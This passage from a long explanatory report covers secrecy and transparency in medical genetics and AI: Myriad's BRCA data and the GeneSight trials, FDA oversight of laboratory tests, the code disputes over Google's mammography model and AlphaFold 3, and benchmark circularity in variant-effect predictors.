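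Myriad lost its key patents in June 2013, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely for having isolated it. The court still allowed patents on complementary DNA, a version that laboratories make without the non-coding parts of the gene, but most genetic tests do not need it. An appeals court had already struck down Myriad's broad patents on methods of comparing BRCA sequences, so the ruling allowed other laboratories to offer BRCA tests.

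The ruling did not affect the database, because Myriad held it as a trade secret and had never patented it. To get a patent, an owner must publish the invention, and the patent expires after about 20 years, whereas a trade secret can be kept private with no fixed time limit. Robert Cook-Deegan, then at Duke University, worried about this at the time, telling *Our Shared Code* that databases and trade secrets "don’t expire like patents do."

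### The public databases

The National Center for Biotechnology Information, a US government body, set up ClinVar in 2013. Laboratories submit the variants they find and their classification of each one, and anybody can look them up. Laboratories can see where their classifications differ and compare their reasoning. To protect privacy, ClinVar does not hold individual patients' cases, so the evidence behind a classification can stay with the laboratory.

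Myriad would not share its classifications, but it had sent them to doctors in patients' reports. Through the Sharing Clinical Reports Project, cancer genetics clinics across the country pooled the results Myriad had reported to them since 2006 and added them to ClinVar, according to The Forward's *Genetics Lab Refuses To Share Data That Could Save Lives*.

Myriad's new competitors also had reason to share, since none of them could catch up alone. Firms such as Invitae, Ambry and GeneDx submitted variants and competed on price, speed and the range of genes they tested. Much of their data also went into BRCA Exchange, a free international resource for BRCA1 and BRCA2. Its first release, in October 2016, listed 11,923 variants, fewer than Myriad had. By March 2024 the resource listed 72,467.

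Patients and an insurer also put pressure on Myriad directly. In 2016 four patients, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, filed a federal privacy complaint about access to the genetic data Myriad held on them (ACLU, *Health Information Privacy Complaint*, 2016). The insurer Aetna said it would favour laboratories that deposited data in ClinVar, according to Scientific American's *Myriad Genetics Embroiled in Breast-Cancer Data Fight*.

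Myriad continued to criticize the public data. PLOS's *Dueling BRCA Databases* reports that in 2017 the company announced a study that found a "wide gap" in quality between its own BRCA classifications and those in a common public database. The complaint had some basis, since ClinVar does contain errors and outdated entries. But readers could look up only the public classifications, and the patient histories that might have shown Myriad to be right were in its own database.

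### Myriad's present sharing policy

The company has since changed its policy. It announced that it would start submitting variants from its hereditary cancer test to ClinVar in 2023, according to 360Dx's *Myriad Genetics to Submit Hereditary Cancer Risk Variants to ClinVar in 2023*. In the 2025 white paper, Myriad commits to submitting all new "clinically actionable" variants and all reclassified ones every quarter, along with some others. Myriad submitted more than 20,000 cancer-related classifications in 2023 and 2024, according to the white paper.

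Few of them concern the two genes that made the company's name. By April 2024 Myriad had made 15,099 submissions on all genes, according to ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc* page. The total included 1,549 for APC, a colon cancer gene, but only 119 for BRCA1 and 185 for BRCA2. ClinVar Miner's *Variants in gene BRCA1* and *Variants in gene BRCA2*, which tabulate ClinVar's contents, show these counts for late 2025:

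| Submitter | BRCA1 variants | BRCA2 variants |
|---|---|---|
| All submitters | 13,415 | 19,967 |
| Labcorp (formerly Invitae) | 6,592 | 13,024 |
| Ambry Genetics | 4,914 | 10,369 |
| Sharing Clinical Reports Project | 770 | 1,462 |
| Myriad Genetics | 188 | 371 |

The clinics that passed on Myriad's reports have submitted about four times as many BRCA variants to ClinVar as Myriad has. Myriad has submitted 559, less than 5% of its collection, which already exceeded 11,923 in 2016. This is probably because its policy covers only new or reclassified variants, and Myriad classified most of its BRCA variants years ago.

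The old collection matters less than it did, because other laboratories now have large ones. It would still be useful for the rarest variants.

### What GeneSight combines

GeneSight is meant to reduce the trial and error in treating depression. Fewer than 40% of patients reach remission on their first antidepressant, and each drug can take several weeks to work, according to *Persistent benefit of pharmacogenomic testing on initial remission and response rates*. Genes can affect treatment in two ways. Some determine how fast the body breaks a drug down, so a patient with a slow version of an enzyme builds up more of the drug from a normal dose. Others affect the brain proteins that the drug acts on.

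The version of GeneSight used in its main trial tested for 59 variants in eight genes, according to *Comparing sensitivity to change*. Six of the genes code for drug-processing enzymes, and two code for proteins that respond to or transport serotonin. The formula weighted their combined influence on each of 38 drugs and put each drug in one of three categories: use as directed, use with caution, or use with increased caution and more frequent monitoring.

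Myriad discloses the genes, drugs and categories GeneSight uses, but not the weights. An outsider who knows a patient's genes can follow published guidelines for prescribing some antidepressants based on their version of a single gene, but cannot work out how GeneSight balances a slow enzyme against a fast one when both break down the same drug.

Inferring the formula from reports would also be hard. Even if each gene had only three relevant versions, eight genes would give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations for each drug, and many would be too rare to collect.

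A trial avoids this problem by comparing patients whose doctors saw the report with patients whose doctors did not. But because the trial tests the report as a whole, better results in the first group cannot show whether the secret weighting helped or whether free single-gene guidelines would have done just as well.

### The GUIDED trial

Assurex Health, which developed GeneSight and is now part of Myriad, paid for that main trial, GUIDED. The published analysis covered 1,167 outpatients with depression who had not done well on at least one antidepressant. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew who was in which group, but the prescribing doctors did, since they had to use the report.

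The primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance as the main measure of success, was the average improvement on a 17-question depression scale after eight weeks. *Pharmacogenomics and the Management of Mood Disorders* reports that symptoms fell by 27.2% with GeneSight and 24.4% without it. The trial failed by the usual standard, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the test did nothing (p = 0.107).

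Two secondary outcomes were more common with GeneSight: response, meaning that symptoms fell by at least half (p = 0.013), and remission, meaning that they nearly disappeared (p = 0.007). *Clinical utility of combinatorial pharmacogenomic testing in depression* reports similar differences in a smaller Canadian trial with the same main outcome, but none was statistically significant.

| Result after eight weeks | GUIDED, with test | GUIDED, without | Canadian trial, with test | Canadian trial, without |
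|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement | 27.2% | 24.4% | 27.6% | 22.7% |
| Response | 26.0% | 19.9% | 30.3% | 22.7% |
| Remission | 15.3% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 8.3% |

Taken at face value, the GUIDED figures mean one extra response for every 16 patients tested and one extra remission for every 19.

Critics object to taking the secondary outcomes at face value. A trial that measures many outcomes will often find a good one by luck, so researchers name the primary outcome beforehand. *Pharmacogenomic testing for antidepressant treatment selection* calls secondary outcomes "of questionable validity" when the primary one has failed. *Comparing sensitivity to change* offers still weaker evidence because it went further from the original plan. It reanalysed the trial with a six-question version of the scale because its authors expected that version to detect the difference the full one had missed.

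Myriad and other defenders of the test stress response and remission, which matter more to a patient than a group average. They can also cite the Canadian results, which point in the same direction, and two independent meta-analyses that *Psychiatric pharmacogenomics* describes as finding a real but modest benefit. These are fair points, although response and remission are cut-offs on the same 17-question scale and so are not independent confirmation. The test most likely has a small benefit that GUIDED alone did not establish.

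### The PRIME Care trial and insurers

PRIME Care was larger, with 1,944 randomized patients, and had a more independent sponsor, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, though Myriad supplied the tests. *Primary care and mental health providers’ perceptions of implementation of pharmacogenetics testing* describes the design. At 22 of the department's sites, patients and their clinicians received the GeneSight results either within days or after six months. Patients and clinicians therefore knew which group they were in, and their hopes for the test could have affected how patients rated their symptoms.

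Oslin and colleagues published the main results in 2022. The test clearly changed prescribing, since 59.3% of patients with early results received a drug with no predicted gene interaction, compared with 25.7% of the others. Because GeneSight's own formula made those predictions, the figures show that doctors followed the report but not whether it was right. Averaged over 24 weeks, remission was 2.8 percentage points more common in the group with early results. At week 24, 130 patients in that group and 126 in the other were in remission, a difference that was not significant.

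In a 2025 reanalysis, patients who received their test results early reached their first remission sooner, according to *Risk-managed antidepressant prescribing in primary care mental health*, which still calls the evidence for such tests "modest, heterogeneous, and easy to oversell". The two findings are compatible because a first remission counts even if the patient later relapses, so one group can improve sooner while both have similar outcomes in the end. A few weeks less depression would be worthwhile if the effect is real and not a product of patients' expectations.

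Insurers have to decide whether to pay for so small a benefit. UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest US insurers, stopped covering GeneSight and similar multi-gene panels under its commercial plans at the start of 2025. *Psychiatric pharmacogenomics* cites the mismatch between GUIDED's primary and secondary outcomes as a main reason public bodies that assess new treatments remain cautious. More than 40,000 clinicians still ordered the test in the third quarter of 2026, bringing in $40 million, according to *Myriad Genetics Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Walen, 2026).

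### Why the FDA did not review GeneSight

GeneSight could go on sale without FDA review because it is a laboratory-developed test, like most DNA-based tests in the United States. The FDA has reviewed a few DNA-based tests, including AvertD, a test for the risk of opioid addiction.

A 1976 law gave the FDA power over medical devices, which include test kits that companies sell to laboratories. The agency maintained that the law also covered tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, but it generally chose not to enforce the rules for them, a policy known as enforcement discretion. These laboratories still need certification from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, but inspectors assess a laboratory's quality and expertise and do not approve particular tests. Myriad could therefore sell GeneSight without any government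 agency first deciding whether the test's three categories help patients.

The FDA tried for years to change this. It proposed a framework in 2014, promised regulations in 2016 and withdrew the promise after that year's election. Bills in Congress to settle the question failed. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule that added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. It planned to phase out enforcement discretion in five stages from May 2025, according to McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA's Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests*.

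Laboratories sued, and on March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck down the whole rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. He held that Congress had created a separate scheme for laboratory testing in 1988 and put the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services in charge of it, as Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025) explains. On this reading, the FDA had no authority to regulate the tests as devices. AABB, which had joined other health care organizations in opposing the rule, welcomed the outcome in *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). It thought the rule could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care.

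The FDA did not appeal. On September 19, 2025, it deleted the ten words (Gonzalez, 2025, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*). In 2026, laboratories can again sell most tests of this kind without showing the agency any evidence. Clinical Lab Products' *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab Developed Tests* describes this as a return to enforcement discretion, under which the FDA said it could regulate these tests but chose not to. But the agency is in a weaker position than it was before 2024, because a court has now held that it cannot regulate them.

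The rule probably would not have affected GeneSight much in the near term. The FDA had planned to exempt most tests already on the market from premarket review, unless the laboratory changed them significantly. Even a review would have disclosed the formula only to the agency's staff.

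## Google's mammography and protein models: papers published without full code

Google has twice published a model in *Nature* without the code needed to rebuild it. In 2020 its health division described a system that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). In 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Scientists protested both times, and Google later released part of what they had asked for. Unlike Myriad, which never offered its formula for outside review, Google chose a journal that tells authors to share their code, so the two disputes also test how effective such a rule is.

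### The 2020 mammography study

Radiologists who read screening mammograms miss some cancers and recall many healthy women for further tests. McKinney, Godbole and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, trained a system on British and American mammograms and tested it on 25,856 other women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. They compared its decisions with the ones radiologists had made at the time. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy found it within 39 months of a British screen or 27 months of an American one. The system made fewer errors of both kinds:

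| Reduction in errors, in percentage points | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Women with cancer missed | 2.7 | 9.4 |

Two people read each mammogram in Britain, and the British figures compare the system with the first of them. American clinics usually have only one reader.

As a form of external validation, the team also trained the system on British images alone and tested it on American ones. It still reduced false positives by 3.5 percentage points and false negatives by 8.1. In a separate test on 500 American mammograms, the system's AUROC was 0.115 higher than the average for six radiologists. All of these tests used past mammograms, so they could not measure what would happen if doctors acted on the system's advice.

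### The missing code, settings and data

Nine months later, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Nature* that nobody outside Google could check the results, though they did not dispute the results themselves. Their article was titled *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*.

The critics objected mainly to the missing code. Google had said in the paper that it could not release the training code because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". The critics replied that Google could have released the code anyway, with documentation, or packaged it in a container, which bundles a program with the other software it needs. They added that a small artificial dataset would have shown outsiders how to prepare new images. They considered a written description inadequate because small details of the code can considerably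 change a deep-learning model's results.

The description also had gaps. Some concerned hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. Google's system combined three neural networks, known as the lesion, breast and case models, and Haibe-Kains and colleagues listed what the paper gave for each:

| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
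|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer (rule for making adjustments) | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| Momentum (influence of earlier adjustments) | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Batch size (examples per adjustment) | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Length of training | Missing | Stated | Missing |

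Of the 16 settings that applied, the paper clearly stated seven.

The paper also did not give its settings for data augmentation. Developers often train a network on randomly altered copies of its images, such as rotated or stretched ones, so that it learns to ignore such differences. The settings for these alterations can have a large effect on performance.

The last objection was about data. Google had used the British and American images under licence, as the paper properly disclosed, and the critics accepted that privacy rules restrict the sharing of patients' records. They asked for substitutes, such as a list of the model's prediction and the true outcome for each case, from which a statistician could recalculate the published figures, or access to the data for a few trained, independent investigators. They also wanted the trained model, including its weights. Without these materials,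 they wrote, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

### What Google's reply settled

Seven Google researchers replied to Haibe-Kains and colleagues in the same issue. They thanked the critics for pointing out the missing hyperparameters and resolved both complaints about the written description with an addendum to the original paper, which supplied the hyperparameters and more detail on data augmentation.

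The reply also largely met the objection about the British data. Those mammograms came from OPTIMAM, a database that Google had helped to fund and that any researcher can apply to use. Another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had allowed it to share them only with Google, and Google had no right to pass them on. Outsiders therefore still could not check the American results, which were more impressive than the British ones.

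Google did not release the rest of the code. Its researchers said that most of the system was built from components that Google had already made public, including the basic network designs and an augmentation library. They said that much of the remainder moved data in and out and coordinated training across Google's computers, and was "of scant scientific value". That last claim is the weakest part of their reply, because the errors in the Duke chemotherapy signatures arose in this kind of routine data handling. A reader can judge a network design from a paper but cannot tell from it whether the program matched each image to the right patient.

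Google had stronger reasons for withholding the trained model. An attacker can sometimes extract information about the training data from a model's weights, and most of Google's training images were private or restricted. The critics had pointed to differential privacy, techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one patient. The Google researchers replied that protecting vulnerable models was still an open research problem. They added that regulators usually treat such software as a medical device, that doctors might misuse an unregulated copy, and that companies need to earn a return on medical products.

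These are good reasons not to put the model online for anyone to download, but much weaker reasons to refuse a controlled test, such as the later London comparison of eye-disease software. The reply also did not address the request for the model's predictions and the true outcomes, which was probably the easiest item on the critics' list to provide.

An expert team with access to OPTIMAM could use the addendum to train a similar model, but could not exactly reproduce the published results or test the model that produced them.

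### Later tests in British screening

The reply promised extensive testing before any clinical use. In March 2026, Google researchers and British hospitals and universities published two large studies of an updated version, 1.2. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public research body, funded the programme.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran the system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They excluded women whose images Google had already used to train or test it. The results compare the system with the first human reader:

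| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The system found more cancers and flagged more healthy women. In both cases, about 14% of the women flagged had cancer. Sensitivity looks low because the study counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that caused symptoms between screens and those found at the next screen three years later. Some of these may not have been visible on the original image. For cancers that the original screening had found, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%.

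The system flagged 25% of the cancers that later appeared between screens, which suggests it could lead to some earlier diagnoses. But a flag helps only if follow-up tests then find the tumour, and the system marked its precise location in 58% of the flagged cases.

Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to 12 screening sites in London in late 2023 and early 2024. It read 9,266 new cases silently, meaning that its decisions had no effect on any woman's care. The developers had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016. Within roughly two weeks it was clear that the system was flagging far too many women, so the team raised the threshold:

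| Share of women flagged | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team had aimed to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. After the change, the AI narrowly met that target at service 1 but was still more than five points above the reader at service 2.

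Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. In the older data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a recent model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016. The AUROC for individual breasts stayed at 0.98, the same as in the older data, so an evaluation that reported only the AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

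The problem came from newer machines and different patients, so the code that the critics wanted in 2020 would not have revealed it either. Revealing it took a test on current patients at the hospitals that might use the system.

In Britain, a panel decides whether to recall a woman if the first two readers disagree or, at some services, if either wants to recall her. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether the system could replace the second reader. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that needed a panel.

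| Final result after the panel | AI as second reader | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Cases sent to a panel | 5,283 | 3,449 |

The small gain in cancers found was not statistically significant. The benefit was in labour, with 46% fewer ordinary readings even with more panel decisions and the cases the system could not process. In their own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) estimate that readers would spend 36% to 44% less time overall. That matters to a health service short of radiologists, but it is a more modest result than the system achieved on its own.

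The panels account for much of the difference. Among 136 cancers that later appeared between screens, the AI or the first reader had flagged about 44. The panels kept only about 12 of those, compared with about 8 when both readers were human. In all, the panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The tumour's position was known in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of them the AI had failed to mark it correctly, which gave a panel examining the marked spot good reason to dismiss it. The readers also often had earlier mammograms to compare, while the AI uses only the current ones. That may be why, in the study by Kelly and colleagues, it did best on women attending for the first time, flagging 7.1% of them compared with the first reader's 11.8%.

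Google employees co-authored both studies, so neither is an independent check. Outsiders can apply for the images through OPTIMAM, a process that takes 2 to 12 weeks. As of March 2026, the system's decisions had not affected patients' care in any published study, and Xi and Golden acknowledge that more work is needed to prove it is effective in practice.

HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that the findings will inform EDITH, a British trial that compares AI tools at 30 sites. England launched the trial in November 2026 and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

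### AlphaFold 3: a web server in place of code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and drugs. Google DeepMind, which also makes the genetic variant predictors AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome, developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent. DeepMind released working code with the AlphaFold 2 paper in 2021, but the AlphaFold 3 paper, published in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, provided only pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but cannot be run.

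Outsiders could use the model only for non-commercial work, through a free website. They entered the sequence of a protein, added other molecules from a short list, and received a predicted structure with confidence scores. At first they could make only ten predictions a day.

A biologist who had just worked out a protein's structure in the laboratory could compare it with the prediction from AlphaFold 3's website, which is a fair test on new data. The claim that mattered most to drug developers was that AlphaFold 3 predicts how drug-like molecules bind to proteins better than older software does. Users could not test this claim on the website because they could not enter their own molecules. Even if they could have, repeating the paper's main test of the claim, which used 428 structures, would have taken one user about six weeks.

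More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter to *Nature* arguing that the paper did not meet the journal's own standards, and that other researchers could not properly check the model or build on it without code or weights. One of the letter's organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and asked for the code, but did not receive it. Within days of publication, DeepMind said it would release the model for academic use within six months.

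*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial on May 22. The editors said their policy allows exceptions and cited the risk that someone could use such a tool to make biological weapons. They also argued that private companies fund most of the world's research and often publish none of it, so a journal that wants to peer-review their work must be somewhat flexible. That is a reasonable argument for publishing the paper, but it does not explain why a reviewer could not see the code in confidence, which would have protected DeepMind's commercial interests and kept the model away from potential weapon makers.

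DeepMind released the code on November 11, 2024, on these terms:

- Anyone could download the code that runs the model, for non-commercial use.
- Academic researchers could apply for the weights, which DeepMind granted at its discretion.
- Users could not use the model's predictions to train a competing one.

The release did not include the training code. Academic researchers could now test the model on molecules of their choice, but they could not reproduce its training. Drug companies, which had the most reason to test it, could not use the weights.

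By then several groups had built similar models from the published description. MIT researchers released one of them, Boltz-1, the same month, with its training code and permission for commercial use. The success of these models gives some support to Google's claim in the mammography dispute that experts can work from a good description, though it does not confirm the original model's results. But protein researchers have a large public archive of structures to train on. No comparable archive of mammograms linked to later cancers is openly available, so an equally detailed description is much less useful in mammography.

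### What journals require

*Nature* requires a paper that depends on new code to include a statement of whether and how readers can get the code. A statement that the code is unavailable, with a reason, meets this requirement, and the mammography paper included one.

The policy also requires authors to make their data and code promptly available to readers, and to tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit the paper. Editors and reviewers can ask to see code that is central to the main claims. The editors can reject a paper if important code is unavailable, but they can also accept it, so enforcement depends on their willingness to turn down a paper they want. For both Google papers, readers received the extra material months after publication, when the editors could no longer use the threat of rejection, their best means of getting it.

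Leading medical journals have focused their data-sharing rules on clinical trials. Since July 2018, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, has required trial reports to carry a data-sharing statement. Researchers must state whether they will share individual patients' data, but they may decline to share it. The rule would not have covered the 2020 mammography study, which was not a trial. Reporting guidelines, the checklists many journals ask authors to follow, likewise mostly govern what a paper must state.

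*The BMJ* went further in 2024, announcing that it would require authors to share the data and code for the research it publishes. How much this helps someone checking a medical AI depends on which code the authors share. With only the script that calculates a model's AUROC, a reader can check the arithmetic but can't look for leakage.

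## Variant-effect predictors from Google DeepMind and Illumina

Google DeepMind withholds the weights of AlphaMissense, its program for judging whether a change in a protein is likely to cause disease. But it has published the program's scores for every change it covers, which makes AlphaMissense much easier to test than AlphaFold 3 was at its release. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, offers a rival program, PrimateAI-3D, on stricter terms. Each company has reported that its own program beats the others. Even testers with all the scores can struggle to tell which company is right, because the list of disease-causing and harmless changes they usually test against partly depends on such programs.

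### How a score enters a clinical report

A variant-effect predictor scores a change in DNA for how likely it is to be harmful, or how much it disturbs a particular process in the cell. Many of these programs score missense variants, in which a change to one DNA letter swaps one of a protein's building blocks (amino acids) for another. Researchers have found more than 4 million different missense variants in people, and experts have classified about 2% of them, according to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023). This shortage of classifications affects patients directly. Brandes (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics* that only about half of people with a suspected rare genetic disorder get a clear molecular diagnosis.

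A laboratory weighs the score alongside other evidence when it classifies a variant. Many laboratories now use a points-based version of the American guidelines. Evidence that a variant is pathogenic adds 1 point if it is "supporting", 2 if "moderate", 4 if "strong" and 8 if "very strong", and evidence that it is benign subtracts points on the same scale. A total of 0 to 5 means uncertain significance, 6 to 9 likely pathogenic, and 10 or more pathogenic.

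The 2015 guidelines treated a computer prediction as supporting evidence at most. A prediction from some programs can now count for up to 4 points, which alone is too few to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. But if a variant has 5 points from other evidence, a single point from a predictor changes its classification from uncertain to likely pathogenic, which a doctor may act on.

### How the four programs work

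Google DeepMind adapted AlphaMissense from AlphaFold. It trained the model to separate missense variants that are common in humans and closely related primates, which it treated as benign, from variants nobody had seen, which it treated as pathogenic. The model uses related protein sequences and the protein's structure to score each variant from 0 to 1. It classifies 57% of the 71 million possible missense variants as likely benign, 32% as likely pathogenic, and 11% as uncertain.

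PrimateAI-3D also covers missense variants and relies even more on data from other primates. Illumina and its collaborators sequenced more than 800 animals from 233 species. Human proteins are nearly identical to those of other primates, so a variant common in a healthy monkey population is probably harmless in people too. The program learns which parts of a protein lack such harmless variants.

SpliceAI, which Illumina released in 2019, predicts how variants affect splicing, the process in which a cell cuts some stretches out of a gene's RNA copy and joins the rest. Even a variant outside the protein-coding part of a gene can make the cell cut in the wrong place. SpliceAI predicts the cutting sites with and without the variant and scores the difference.

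AlphaGenome takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts 11 types of laboratory measurement, such as how active each gene is and where proteins attach to the DNA. Comparing its predictions for the normal and altered sequences gives a variant's predicted effects. In September 2026, Google DeepMind released such predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome (*AlphaGenome Atlas*, 2026).

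The Atlas holds about 27,000 predictions for an average variant, so it also summarizes them in the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. A small neural network calculates the score from 18 inputs, including AlphaMissense and measures of how little each position has changed in evolution. The score ranks 9 billion variants, so the top 1% contains 90 million. An AVI of 20 puts a variant in that top 1% but does not mean that the variant is 99% likely to be pathogenic, as Switzerland Omics (2026) explains in a commentary on the Atlas.

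AlphaGenome 2 followed on November 11, 2026. It predicts a variant's effects in a tissue or cell type the user specifies, or in the user's own cells if they supply measurements. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues tested it on variants known to change gene activity in immune cells. According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, it found 30% of these variants when the cut-off was set so that 90% of its picks were correct. An adapted version of its predecessor found 16%.

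### What outsiders can obtain in 2026

The table covers the first version of AlphaGenome, because outsiders can so far use the second only through Google's servers.

| | AlphaMissense | PrimateAI-3D | SpliceAI | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed scores | All 71 million missense variants, for anyone | About 70.7 million missense variants, for academics who sign a licence | All single-letter changes within genes and some short insertions and deletions, for non-profit use | All 9 billion single-letter changes, for non-commercial research |
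| Code | Public | Public | Public, under a strict licence | Public |
| Weights | Withheld | None listed in the public repository | Public, for non-commercial use | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Training data | Public databases | Primate variants are public | Public gene annotations | Public, except one licensed set of tissue data |
| Online lookup | Ensembl and other genome websites | Illumina and University of California browsers | Broad Institute website | Atlas website and programming interface |
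| Use by companies | Free, with credit | Paid licence | Paid licence | Through Google Cloud |

AlphaMissense's unreleased weights matter less than they would for most models, because Google DeepMind has published the model's scores for all 216 million possible single amino acid changes in human proteins. No such table could cover every image a mammography system might receive. For testing, the table is nearly as good as the model. It has been free for commercial use since March 2024, and Illumina includes the scores in its own software for interpreting genomes. Outsiders still can't retrain the published model or adapt it to other kinds of variant.

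PrimateAI-3D's licence terms make the program harder to check. According to Illumina's *PrimateAI-3D* repository, researchers must prove an academic affiliation and agree not to pass the scores on before they can get the full table. They can compare the program with its rivals but can't publish the scores behind the comparison, so a reader who wants to recheck it has to sign the same licence. Anyone can look up single variants in the University of California's genome browser, but the site doesn't offer downloads or automated queries (Nassar, 2026, *New PrimateAI-3D and PromoterAI variant impact tracks from Illumina*). That makes the browser impractical for testing the program, which would require looking up thousands of variants by hand.

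In 2024 Illumina was distributing SpliceAI's code under the GPLv3, which lets anyone change and share it. According to a copy of Illumina's *SpliceAI* repository, the code is now under the PolyForm Strict licence, which allows neither. Non-profit researchers can still run the program.

AlphaGenome, by contrast, has become more open. For its first seven months, users had to send their sequences to Google, until the company released the code and weights in January 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, requests for the weights go through immediately, whereas the company decides case by case who gets AlphaFold 3's. The weights of AlphaGenome 2 are due after formal publication. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), Google can end anyone's right to use the first version's weights at any time, and users may not rely on the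 model's predictions for clinical purposes.

### Circularity in the benchmarks

Developers usually test variant-effect predictors on the public classifications in ClinVar. Modern predictors have an AUROC above 0.9 there for many kinds of variant, according to Brandes. But this figure can be too high because of circularity, a form of data leakage in which the predictor and the answers it is tested on are not independent.

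The simplest cause of an inflated benchmark score is overlap between the benchmark and the program's training data. Suppose a program has memorised 300 of the 1,000 variants in a benchmark and gets 80% of the rest right. It scores 86%, but a laboratory can expect it to be right on only 80% of new variants. AlphaMissense did not train on ClinVar's labels. In its chart of AlphaMissense's results, Google DeepMind marks the competing programs that did and warns that their scores are probably too high.

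Removing the shared variants does not fully solve the problem, because variants in the same gene tend to have the same label. Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) drew attention to this in *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants is hindered by two types of circularity*. For example, imagine a benchmark with two genes:

| | Pathogenic variants | Benign variants |
|---|---|---|
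| Gene A | 90 | 10 |
| Gene B | 10 | 90 |

A test set might have 90% of its pathogenic variants in gene A and 10% in gene B, with the reverse split for benign variants. A program that scores every variant in gene A as 0.9 and every variant in gene B as 0.1 would then have an AUROC of 0.90. In a random pair of one pathogenic and one benign variant, the pathogenic one scores higher 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The two are in the same gene 18% of the time, which counts as a tie, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. Within either gene the AUROC is only 0.5, so the scores can't help a doctor tell which of two variants in gene A is harmful.

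A predictor's score may also have helped to create the label used to test it. For example, a laboratory might have 100 variants that each have 5 points from other evidence. It consults a predictor, which gives 60 of them a high score (plus 1 point) and 40 a low score (minus 1). The 60 become likely pathogenic and enter ClinVar with that label. The other 40 stay uncertain, and benchmarks leave out uncertain variants. A later test of the predictor on this group would therefore find it right every time, even if it had assigned the scores at random.

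Avoiding ClinVar in training reduces these problems, but variant frequency can still inflate a predictor's agreement with ClinVar. Google DeepMind trained the AVI score to distinguish variants carried by fewer than about one in 1,000 copies of the genome from more common ones. Laboratories also use frequency as evidence when they classify variants for ClinVar, so a program can match their benign labels partly because it has learned which variants tend to be common. Testing only on rare variants removes much of this advantage.

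PrimateAI-3D shares some of the problem if it learned from human data, but accounts of its training differ. Kyle Farh, who leads Illumina's AI work, told a workshop that the program trained only on primate data and needed no human genetic data, according to the National Academies' *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026). Nassar describes it as also learning from large human population databases.

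### Illumina's claim to lead every category

Farh (2025) wrote in *Illumina leads the industry in genomic AI* that PrimateAI-3D beat 15 other machine-learning methods in every category of a comparison, and that no competitor came second more than once. The comparison used six clinical benchmarks and four groups of people: participants in UK Biobank and patients with neurodevelopmental disorders, autism or congenital heart disease. Testing on groups of people was a good choice because researchers can check whether high-scoring variants are more common in sick people without relying on anyone's classification of those variants.

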